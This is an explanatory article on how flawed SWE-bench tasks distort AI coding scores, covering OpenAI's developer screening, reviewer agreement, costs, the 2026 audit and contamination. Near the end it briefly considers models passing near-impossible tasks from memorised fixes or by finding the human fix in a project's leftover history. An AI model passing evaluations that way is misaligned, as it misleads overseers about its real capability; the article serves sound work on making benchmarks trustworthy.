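# Expert screening of benchmark tasks before claims about AI capability

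## How a flawed task distorts a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers run different models on the same tasks and treat the share each model gets right as a measure of its ability. A task is broken if, because of faulty wording or grading, its result doesn't show whether a model has the skill being tested. The main defence is expert screening, in which people qualified in the subject review each task, then keep, repair or discard it. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after professional developers had screened an older benchmark, SWE-bench.

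### What a SWE-bench task contains

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer had addressed with a pull request (a proposed set of changes). The benchmark includes only pull requests that the project had accepted and that also edited its tests. The changes to the code became the reference solution, called the gold patch, and the changes to the tests supplied the hidden tests.

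A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it has to write a patch. It does not receive the tests or the reference solution. Jimenez and colleagues also withheld any discussion after the first commit of the pull request, since it might reveal the answer.

The grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference solution is in place, so they check the repair itself. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after, and check that the patch has broken nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. A typical task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so often only one test checks whether the model has fixed the problem.

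Nobody wrote that test for a benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that developers mostly wrote such tests to confirm that one fix works, not to accept every fix that works. For the grade to be right, passing the tests must be both necessary and sufficient for a correct solution. If it isn't necessary, some correct solutions fail (false negatives), and if it isn't sufficient, some wrong ones pass (false positives).

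### An example: scikit-learn-14520

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The task description consists entirely of a user's report that a method of `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns text into numbers, accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it and always uses `copy=False`. The report links to the two relevant lines of code and ends with the user asking whether they have missed something.

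A developer could reasonably make the `copy` argument work, delete it, or keep it and document that it has no effect. The project chose to phase it out. The hidden test calls the method with `copy=True` and passes only if the code raises a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard notice that a feature will be removed. The warning must also state, in exact words, that the parameter "is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and that support for it will end in 0.24. A patch fails if it makes `copy` work, which is arguably what the user wanted, or if it deprecates the argument in different words. Contributors settled on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

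A very good engineer could guess the version numbers in the message, 0.22 and 0.24, but not the wording around them, because scikit-learn's release notes for version 0.22 state only that public features go through a deprecation cycle of two minor versions. In the same notes, scikit-learn announced that it would use a different class of warning, `FutureWarning`, for all deprecations from then on. Debian's *text.py*, a packaged copy of the later file, raises the agreed message as a `FutureWarning`. The benchmark's test expects the earlier class, which Python treats as separate, so the code that scikit-learn later shipped would fail it.

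### Kinds of flaw

Five kinds of flaw recur in the literature on SWE-bench.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The description leaves out something needed to pass | False negative |
| Overly strict test | The test rejects correct solutions that differ from the reference solution in an unstated detail | False negative |
| Test of unstated behaviour | The test checks for something the description never asked for | False negative |
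| Low-coverage test | The test checks too little, so wrong or incomplete solutions pass | False positive |
| Unreliable test environment | Tests fail because of, say, the operating system or Python version | False negative |

The first three overlap, and scikit-learn-14520 arguably has all of them. A vague description does little harm unless the tests reject a sensible reading of it. OpenAI's labels have shifted because these flaws overlap. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls overly strict tests "narrow" and tests of unstated behaviour "wide". By July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the "wide" category had become "underspecified prompts". When a test checks behaviour that the description leaves out, either one can be labelled as the flaw, and the label mostly indicates which one a screener should repair.

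The typical cases look different, though. In pylint-4551, a user wants a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer made up and that appears nowhere in the description. A patch that reads type hints correctly but has no function of that name crashes on import. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks whose tests call newly invented names, because even a human could not guess them, but this one got through. In sympy-18199, by contrast, the tests check entire fixes that the task description omits. The original pull request fixed three separate faults in one mathematical function, and the description covers one. OpenAI found that models often repaired the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

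A task description can also be misleading. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) mentions an issue that suggests using a `FutureWarning`, which the reference solution did not use. OpenAI puts such misleading prompts in a separate category.

Careful people disagree about how much a task can fairly leave solvers to infer. Brand and Denain counted a task as erroneous because the issue mentions a failure with negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes, though they described this as a deliberately strict reading. On Aggarwal and Hu's scale, a test that runs the same function on related inputs is normally fine. Their criterion is useful for screeners. The tests should accept every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write if they knew the repository and had read the description, but had seen neither the tests nor the original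 fix.

Tests with low coverage can inflate a benchmark score by passing incorrect solutions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting function, `PolyFit()`, that must handle missing values. The test uses only data in which both variables have missing values, so an incorrect patch from an IBM coding agent passed.

A second case, from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is more debatable. It concerns django-10973, a request to change how the web framework Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database client. The new method accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test uses a password that is already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong because a numeric password would break them. But their summary of the request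 does not mention numeric passwords, so a sceptic could object that their stricter test checks for unstated behaviour.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of coding tasks in less common programming languages, shows that changing the tests alone can change a grade. Its builders repaired some faulty tests and regraded the same patches, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written. In one task, three patches did what the description asked but failed an assertion about an older text format that they still supported. All three passed after the repair. In another task, an incomplete solution passed until the builders added a test for behaviour that the description explicitly required. The two cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common either fault is.

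### The arithmetic

The effect on a score follows from a weighted average. Let *b* be the share of broken tasks, *p* the model's pass rate on the sound tasks and *g* its pass rate on the broken ones. The observed score *S* is then

S = (1 − b)p + bg

A model that solves 90% of sound tasks can score anywhere from 63% to 93% on a benchmark where 30% of tasks are broken, depending on *g*, its pass rate on the broken tasks. If the broken tasks have tests so strict that nothing passes, then *g* = 0 and the score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. If their tests are so lenient that everything passes, then *g* = 1 and the score is 63% + 30% = 93%.

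Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the size of the error, S − p = b(g − p). For the strong model above, strict tests lower the score by 27 points, while lenient ones raise it by only 3. For a weak model with *p* = 0.2, lenient tests have the larger effect, raising the score to 44%, while strict ones lower it to 14%. Strict tests therefore matter most for the best models, which is one reason they get more attention as scores rise. They also limit the maximum score, since no model can score above 1 − b when *g* = 0.

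A reviewer who knows only *b* cannot correct a score. If a model scores 63% and 30% of the tasks are broken, its true pass rate could be anything from 47% (if it passed every broken task) to 90% (if it passed none). Differences in *g* can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model has *p* = 0.9 and fails every broken task, while another has *p* = 0.8 but passes half of them, perhaps because its training data contained the solutions (contamination). The first scores 63% and the second 71%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

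Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read the description and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks as having tests that reject reasonable fixes. The top 30 submissions to the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the tasks gives an average score of about 75%, some 13 points below the rate on unflagged tasks. The tests probably don't account for all of that gap, because harder tasks were flagged more often. But among tasks of similar difficulty, solve rates were more than 50 points lower on the flagged ones, so difficulty can't explain the whole gap either.

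Estimates of how much lenient tests inflate scores vary much more. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* puts the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified at 2.3%, based on an earlier project that generated extra tests. Yu and colleagues wrote plausible but wrong patches, then wrote tests to catch them. These stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

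It is harder to say how many of those rejections were deserved. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which their own new tests had tied the answer to details of the reference solution. They corrected these before reporting the results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 is the number of tasks with bad added tests, not the share of valid patches that the stronger tests reject. The 2.3% looks too low to capture everything that weak tests let through, while accepting the larger drop means agreeing with Yu and colleagues about cases like the numeric password.

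### Why both errors matter for safety

In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking model capabilities that could lead to catastrophic harm, included a risk category called Model Autonomy. The ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of that category's "Medium" level, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for it. OpenAI said it examined the benchmark because of the risk of underestimating or overestimating performance.

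An underestimate can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model scores 75% on a benchmark, but 30% of the tasks are impossible to pass. Even a model that passed every other task would score only 70%, so the developer would never add the safeguards.

An overestimate can lead a developer to restrict a model that poses little risk, or to direct safety work at the wrong problem. It can also make a model look more dependable than it is. Yu and colleagues warn that patches that pass weak tests may lack input checks or error handling, and so introduce security holes when deployed. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and can affect research priorities.

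In 2024 OpenAI believed that flaws in SWE-bench mainly made models' scores too low, and the screening it organised reflected that belief. Developers rated a random sample of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions. They had no scale for rating tests that were too easy to pass, and could report these only in a free-text field.

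## How developers screened SWE-bench, and what it cost

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 SWE-bench tasks themselves, carefully enough to be confident in the answers, and used them as an entry test that every developer had to pass. Candidates got detailed feedback, so the test also served as training. The 93 developers OpenAI took on all had experience with Python, but not necessarily with Django, scikit-learn or the other ten projects, so OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase.

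The developers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 tasks, so the share they found flawed is also an estimate of the share among all 2,294. Three developers reviewed each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per developer. OpenAI wanted three opinions because a single reviewer easily misses a flaw, and because it is often debatable whether something is a flaw.

### The review form

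Every reviewer followed OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. They opened the original pull request, looked through the relevant code, and then read the issue text. They had to imagine being an experienced engineer with access to the code but nobody to ask. They could not follow links or read the discussion under the issue, because a model would not be given either.

Next the reviewer studied the reference solution and the tests, and judged whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests". The form included a warning to watch for function names, variable names and error messages that came from the reference solution but were not in the issue. The reviewer made both judgements on a scale from 0 to 3.

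| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with "room for ambiguity" | May reject "perfectly reasonable solutions" |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or aimed at something else |

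OpenAI chose four levels instead of a yes or no to record finer differences, though its filter later only separated ratings of 1 or lower from ratings of 2 or higher. That distinction depends heavily on judgment, since developers can disagree about whether a solution is unusual or reasonable. The form gave an example task for every level, and used scikit-learn-14520 to illustrate a 2 for issue text and a 3 for tests.

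Reviewers had to explain each score in at least 100 characters. They also estimated whether an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours for the task. They assumed that someone had already cleared up any ambiguity, so that a vague but easy task would not count as hard. They then answered yes or no to whether the task had any other major problem, with space to explain, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The filter OpenAI describes does not use the confidence rating.

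The test question has the heading "False Negatives", and nothing on the form prompted reviewers to look for wrong patches that would pass. OpenAI's test labels therefore measure only how strict the tests are, and anyone who reuses them can't take a 0 to mean that the tests catch wrong solutions. But *SPICE* (Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) calls the score "test coverage", and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) treats it as if it also measured whether tests let incorrect solutions through.

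The form can also be criticized for showing reviewers the fix before they judged the issue text, since a vague request looks clearer to someone who already knows the answer. Aggarwal and Hu withheld the reference solution from their AI judges partly to avoid this anchoring. Showing it did not measurably change the judges' accuracy on 138 tasks, but human reviewers may be more susceptible.

### The most-severe-label rule

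OpenAI counted labels of 0 and 1 as minor and labels of 2 and 3 as severe. It removed a task if any of the three reviewers gave a severe label on any question, even if the other two disagreed. It also removed any task for which a reviewer had reported another major problem. OpenAI accepted that this would remove some sound tasks because it wanted more confidence in the rest.

Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had a severe label for the issue text and 61.1% had one for the tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of the tasks had both flaws. Most of the removed tasks failed the question about tests, and only 7.2% of the tasks passed it but were removed because of another question.

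About 539 tasks passed the screening. To reduce these to 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take over an hour, then filled the remaining places at random. SWE-bench Verified therefore contains nearly every task that passed.

Even with that preference, only 45 of the 500 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour. Before screening, about 377 of the 1,699 tasks (22%) were. If OpenAI kept every long task that survived, about 12% of the long tasks passed screening, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. One likely reason is that larger changes have more details for a test to check. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the reference solutions averaged 78 lines for tasks whose tests all three reviewers rejected, and 14 lines for tasks whose tests all three accepted.

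*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a similar benchmark in other programming languages, followed OpenAI's guidelines but combined the labels differently. Two reviewers labelled each task, compared their answers and agreed on one. *Multi-SWE-bench* kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66%, about twice OpenAI's rate. The tasks also differed, so the rule for combining labels can't explain the whole difference. Reviewers who discuss their labels can correct a careless flag, but one can also talk the other out of a valid objection.

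### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how the most-severe-label rule helps. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tasks are broken. Each reviewer flags 20% of the sound tasks and misses 50% of the broken ones, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

A sound task has a 0.8³ = 51.2% chance of passing three reviews, and a broken one has a 0.5³ = 12.5% chance. That leaves 256 sound tasks and about 63 broken ones. About 32% of all tasks pass, and about 20% of those are broken.

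| Rule | Sound tasks kept | Broken tasks kept | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 400 | 250 | 38% |
| Majority of three | 448 | 250 | 36% |
| Any one of three can remove | 256 | 63 | 20% |
| Any one of six can remove | 131 | 8 | 6% |

When reviewers miss faults this often, a majority vote is hardly better than a single reviewer. It keeps more of the sound tasks but just as many broken ones. The most-severe-label rule removes far more of the broken tasks, but it also removes almost half of the sound ones.

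A high removal rate shows that a screening was strict, but not how many of the remaining tasks are broken. The 32% survival rate in the example is close to OpenAI's actual rate, but this doesn't mean that 20% of SWE-bench Verified is broken. Suppose only 20% of the original tasks were broken, and each reviewer wrongly flagged 27% of the sound tasks and missed 30% of the broken ones. About 32% would again survive, but fewer than 2% of the survivors would be broken.

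Everything so far assumes that reviewers make errors independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption about software, that programs written by different people to the same specification fail independently. The programs sometimes contained the same mistake, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) recounts. Reviewers with the same training, form and reference solution could easily share blind spots too.

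Suppose that 100 of the 500 broken tasks have a fault that no reviewer ever notices, and that each reviewer misses 37.5% of the other 400. Each reviewer still misses half of the broken tasks overall, but about 121 broken tasks survive three reviews instead of 63, and they make up 32% of the remaining tasks. Three more reviewers would make the benchmark worse, because they would remove another 125 sound tasks but only about 20 broken ones, raising the broken share to 44%.

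### How far the reviewers agreed

OpenAI published all its reviewers' labels, so outsiders could check how consistent they were. Bhatia and colleagues reduced each label to severe or not severe and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In an example from Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two people sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. Alpha is only 0.095, because they would be expected to agree on between five and six by chance alone.

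For OpenAI's labels, Bhatia and colleagues report an alpha of 0.24 for the issue text (0.21 elsewhere in their paper) and 0.41 for the tests. These values are well below 0.67, roughly the minimum they take from Krippendorff's recommendations.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that at least one reviewer flagged the issue text of about 650 tasks, but all three flagged only 61 of them. At least one reviewer flagged the tests of about 1,038 tasks, and all three flagged 321 of those. From these counts, two randomly chosen reviewers of the same task would agree about the issue text 77% of the time and about the tests 72% of the time. Alpha is still lower for the issue text because it corrects for chance agreement. Reviewers passed most of the issue texts, so chance alone would produce about 70% agreement there, compared with about 52% for the tests.

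A rough estimate from the counts and the alphas is that only one reviewer objected in about two thirds of the tasks flagged for issue text, and in about 40% of those flagged for tests. The second figure is sensitive to rounding in the published alpha. A majority vote would have overruled all of these objections. Some were surely mistaken, but others may have identified real faults that the other reviewers missed.

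Unanimous reviewers can also be wrong. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* re-examined about 660 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted and discarded 148, chiefly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue did not state. The form had warned reviewers about this flaw, and all three reviewers of django-15869 caught a similar one. That issue asks for an old template filter to be deprecated, but the test checks the exact wording of the warning.

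Some of the 148 tests may be fair. For example, one Django test expects a message ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'". This is the standard format of Python's argument parser, which the issue names, so a natural fix would produce the message without guessing. Some of the 148 were also rejected on other screening questions and never reached SWE-bench Verified. But even if half of them are harmless, about 11% of the tests that three people accepted have a fault they knew to look for. That would be surprising if the reviewers' errors were independent, unless individual reviewers missed this fault very often.

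The same researchers found 34 tasks whose issue texts all three reviewers had passed even though, in the researchers' view, key information was available only through a link. Their example, matplotlib-25859, is less convincing as a reviewer's error, because the missing code is in an embedded image and OpenAI had told reviewers to assume that such images would be visible. A model that receives only text would still lack that code, but this flaw in the screening came from the instructions.

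### What the screening cost

Bhatia and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified took 2,265 hours of reviewing and cost about $170,000, or $340 for each of its 500 tasks. Their calculation has four people spending 20 minutes on each of 1,699 tasks, at $75 an hour. They based the cost on market rates for freelance engineers, not on OpenAI's accounts.

The fourth person is a moderator who settles disagreements, but OpenAI describes no such role. It says that three experts reviewed each task independently and that it then resolved any disagreement automatically by using the most severe label. Dividing the 2,265 hours among the three actual reviews per task gives 27 minutes per review, but that figure is inflated because the total includes the moderator's time. Without a moderator, the same assumptions give 1,699 hours and about $127,000, or $255 per task kept.

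But 20 minutes may be too low. Bhatia and colleagues used OpenAI's form to screen 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection. Two people reviewed each task, and the work took 882 hours, or about 32 minutes per review. At that pace, OpenAI's 5,097 reviews would have taken nearly 2,700 hours and cost about $200,000. A range of $130,000 to $200,000 therefore seems reasonable for the reviews alone. Preparing the entry test, training candidates and learning the codebases would add to that. Bhatia's team often needed up to two hours to get used to a new project.

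That team consisted of seven software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional development experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels and met daily to settle unclear cases, but their agreement was still poor. Over the seven weeks of reviewing, alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue text and from about zero to 0.39 for the tests. Agreement on the tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed at length, and lowest when they reached SQLGlot, which they did not know well. All seven reported burnout.

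Bhatia and colleagues conclude that small teams cannot build such a benchmark by hand at scale. They have a reason to stress the difficulty, since their paper promotes an automated substitute, also called SPICE. Still, their results suggest that familiarity with a project matters more than general skill, and that a screener should recruit people who have worked on the code.

SPICE has a language model label each task three times and takes the majority label. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that labeling 1,000 tasks costs $5.10 with SPICE and $100,000 with human reviewers, or $75,000 without a moderator. They report that SPICE identifies unsolvable tasks with 67% accuracy. On 110 tasks, it agreed with the majority of OpenAI's reviewers 87.3% of the time for issue text and 68.5% for tests.

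The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a majority of reviewers flagged the issue text in only about one in eight of all 1,699 tasks. If the 110 tasks were typical, a tool that passed every issue text would agree with the majority about 87% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues recommend that people review the tool's labels for the tests.

Newer models alone did not fix the problem. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, which promotes a rival tool, ran SPICE with three models from 2026. Depending on the model, SPICE wrongly flagged 7% to 29% of the clear Python issue texts and 8% to 25% of the sound Python tests. Other designs do better. For example, Aggarwal and Hu's pair of AI judges caught 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

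In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, the host suggested to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, that the triple review had been unnecessary and had only tripled the cost. Glaese disagreed, saying "we had to do it" and "Maybe we should have done more." A reviewer has to understand the problem and the patch in the context of the whole codebase, and Glaese thought this was hard enough to need three opinions.

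More reviews would have caught faults that a third to a half of careful readers notice, but few of those that almost everyone overlooks. Olivia Watkins, an OpenAI researcher who took part in the same conversation, said that faults are much easier to find when the reviewer can see a strong model's best attempt. In 2024, the form gave reviewers only the reference solution for comparison. When OpenAI re-examined some of the tasks for its 2026 audit, it assigned at least six engineers to each.

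## What screening did to SWE-bench scores, and the errors it missed

In August 2024, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Both scores came from the same scaffold, Agentless. A scaffold is the software that lets a model search and edit a project's files, and the choice of scaffold can change a score a great deal. With another scaffold, SWE-Agent, GPT-4o scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Brand and Denain.

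### Did the tasks just get easier?

OpenAI had expected scores to rise once it removed unfair tasks. But screening also shifted the benchmark toward shorter tasks, increasing the share rated as taking under an hour from 77.8% to 91%.

The shift toward shorter tasks would account for less than 3 of the 17 points even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks in the original benchmark. In that case, it would have solved 16/0.778 = 20.6% of the shorter ones, and raising their share to 91% would lift its score from 16% to 18.7%. This calculation ignores any change in the mix of tasks under an hour, such as more ten-minute fixes and fewer forty-minute ones.

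OpenAI tested whether scores rose only because screening left a larger share of easy tasks. It compared pass rates within each of its four difficulty levels, averaged over several scaffolds. If only the mix of difficulties had changed, these rates would have stayed the same, as they roughly did for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset chosen to be easier. For SWE-bench Verified they rose, most clearly in the two easiest levels, which contain most of the tasks. Most of the increase therefore probably came from removing unfair tasks, though the levels are broad, so reviewers may still have kept the simpler tasks within each one, and OpenAI ran each scaffold only once.

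The two scores also show how GPT-4o did on the tasks that OpenAI removed. Screening kept 31.7% of the sample and removed 68.3%, so if *x* is the pass rate on the removed tasks,

0.16 = 0.317 × 0.332 + 0.683x

which gives *x* ≈ 8%, or about 93 of the 1,160 removed tasks. This assumes that the sample represents the whole of SWE-bench, that the 500 tasks represent all 539 or so that passed screening, and that the two runs are comparable. The second assumption is slightly off, because the tasks left out at the end were short ones. But even if GPT-4o would have solved half of those, *x* falls only to about 7.5%.

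So not all of the removed tasks were impossible. If GPT-4o solved the sound ones at the same 33.2% rate and none of the broken ones, about a quarter of the removed tasks were sound. The true share could be higher, since the removed tasks were longer on average, or lower, since weak tests may have let some wrong solutions pass. OpenAI described the filtering as "likely to be overzealous".

Screening also narrowed what a score can show. About 87% of the remaining tasks are bug fixes and only 9% are feature requests, according to an Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite. The reference solutions change an average of 5 lines in tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes and 14 lines in those rated as taking 15 minutes to an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects, but much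 weaker evidence that it can handle the vague requests engineers often get.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, so it selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

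They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be broken. Of these, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 tested behaviour that the task didn't specify, and 7 had other faults. OpenAI described the broken tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" even for the best model or human.

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for o3's failures, and o3 is much more likely to fail a task with an unfair test. o3 consistently solved the other 362, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable fix, unless o3 had memorised the answers. Some may well have tests that are too lenient, but a study of failures wouldn't reveal that.

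All three original reviewers of each of the 82 tasks had accepted it, so reviewers had missed or excused faults 246 times. Some of these faults were easy to spot. The 2024 form warned reviewers about function names, yet they accepted pylint-4551, whose tests need `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention. They also accepted sympy-18199, although the pull request they had to open lists three bugs in its first lines and the issue describes only one. A screener could catch the pylint fault mechanically by listing every name the tests use and checking that each appears in the issue or the old code.

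OpenAI published all of its reviewers' labels in 2024, but *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish labels for the individual tasks in the audit. Outsiders therefore can't check the 82 judgements or recalculate a model's score with those tasks excluded.

### How models passed nearly impossible tasks

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the field's progress over the previous six months.

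One of the 31 was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and chose to include it. Its training data evidently included information about later versions of Django. That information need not have come from the benchmark, since it is also in Django's public release notes.

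OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details that a model could have learned only from training. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed those details in its prompts. All three models reproduced parts of the original fix or description for at least some tasks.

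OpenAI's published examples vary in strength. The most convincing is from Gemini 3 Flash, which received only a task's ID and reproduced the changed line of code and its line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but the comment was already in the project before the fix, so the model could have learned it from ordinary source code. GPT-5.2's patch for django-11451, which OpenAI calls the "exact gold patch", adds the same two lines as the reference solution but puts them before the code that looks for a username under another field name, instead of after it. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were contaminated, so it isn't clear how many of the 31 passes depended on memory.

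Contamination distorts scores most on broken tasks. A capable model can solve a sound task without having seen the answer, but prior knowledge may be the only practical way to pass a task like django-14725, so a pass there reflects exposure more than skill. For this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro instead.

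If no model could pass any of the 82 broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Seventeen of the 88 entries on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated on September 1, 2026, score higher than that. Claude Opus 5 is first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room left to rise.

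Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were broken, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had rejected. Several explanations are possible:

- The model may remember the fixes, or later versions of the code.
- It may be good at guessing unstated details. OpenAI concedes that some models might come up with the name `get_annotation` by themselves.
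- The engineers may have been too harsh, and called some tasks broken that were only hard.
- The model may have found the answer in its working files. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research group's page on the benchmark, explains that its testers delete each project's later history and block network access so that models can't look up the human fix. Vals AI describes isolated sandboxes but does not mention deleting the history.

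The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these, but Vals AI's results by difficulty suggest that the remaining failures have little to do with how long a task would take a person. DeepSeek's model solved all 45 tasks rated over an hour but failed 18 shorter ones. GPT-5.2, by contrast, solved 89% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes but only 38% of those rated one to four hours.

### Why estimates of the error rate differ

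In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gave 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the 5% to 10% estimate. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators put the highest achievable score at 87% to 95%, which would mean that 5% to 13% of the tasks can't be passed.

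METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a lower figure in March 2026. It asked maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written patches, including 31 that had failed the benchmark's tests. Those 31 patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the issues.

| Source | Tasks examined | How they were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
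| Brand and Denain | 40 | Unsolved by five leading submissions | 14 invalid (35%) |
| OpenAI | 138 | Not consistently solved by o3 | 82 broken (59.4%) |
| METR | 27 | Had a patch that failed the tests | 1 with a valid patch rejected (3.7%) |

Part of the gap exists because OpenAI's engineers judged whether the task was fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept a particular patch. If a patch for an unfair task is also bad, the maintainers would reject it and METR would record no error.

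The models in METR's study failed about 44% of the tasks. If 16.4% of tasks were broken and never passed, they would account for roughly 37% of the failures, or about 10 of the 27 issues. But the maintainers accepted only a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. If patches for the broken tasks were equally good, METR should have found roughly three to five wrongly rejected patches. It found one, but the difference could be chance in such a small sample. With one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

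Brand and Denain found fewer flaws than OpenAI even though they counted borderline cases as invalid, which should have raised their estimate. A likely reason is that OpenAI put more effort into each task. At least six engineers looked for faults, and Watkins told Latent Space she believed they could compare the tests with models' solutions. Brand and Denain also started from a smaller group of failures. They excluded any task that even one of their five submissions had solved, although a model can pass a broken task by luck or from memory.

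The share of failures caused by broken tasks also depends on how strong the model is. Suppose again that 16.4% of tasks are broken and that no model passes them. A model that solves 40% of the sound tasks fails the other 60%, which make up 50.2% of the benchmark. Broken tasks then cause 16.4/(16.4 + 50.2), or about 25%, of its failures. For a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks, failures on sound tasks are only 4.2% of the benchmark, so broken tasks cause about 80% of its failures. Two careful auditors could therefore report 25% and 80% for the same benchmark because they examined the failures of different models.

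### Wrong patches that passed

In 2024, the reviewers' form had only a free-text field for reporting tests that let incorrect patches through, and researchers later found many such patches. For *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, then ran them on both the reference solution and patches from AI coding agents. When a patch behaved differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were too weak. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Of 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong.

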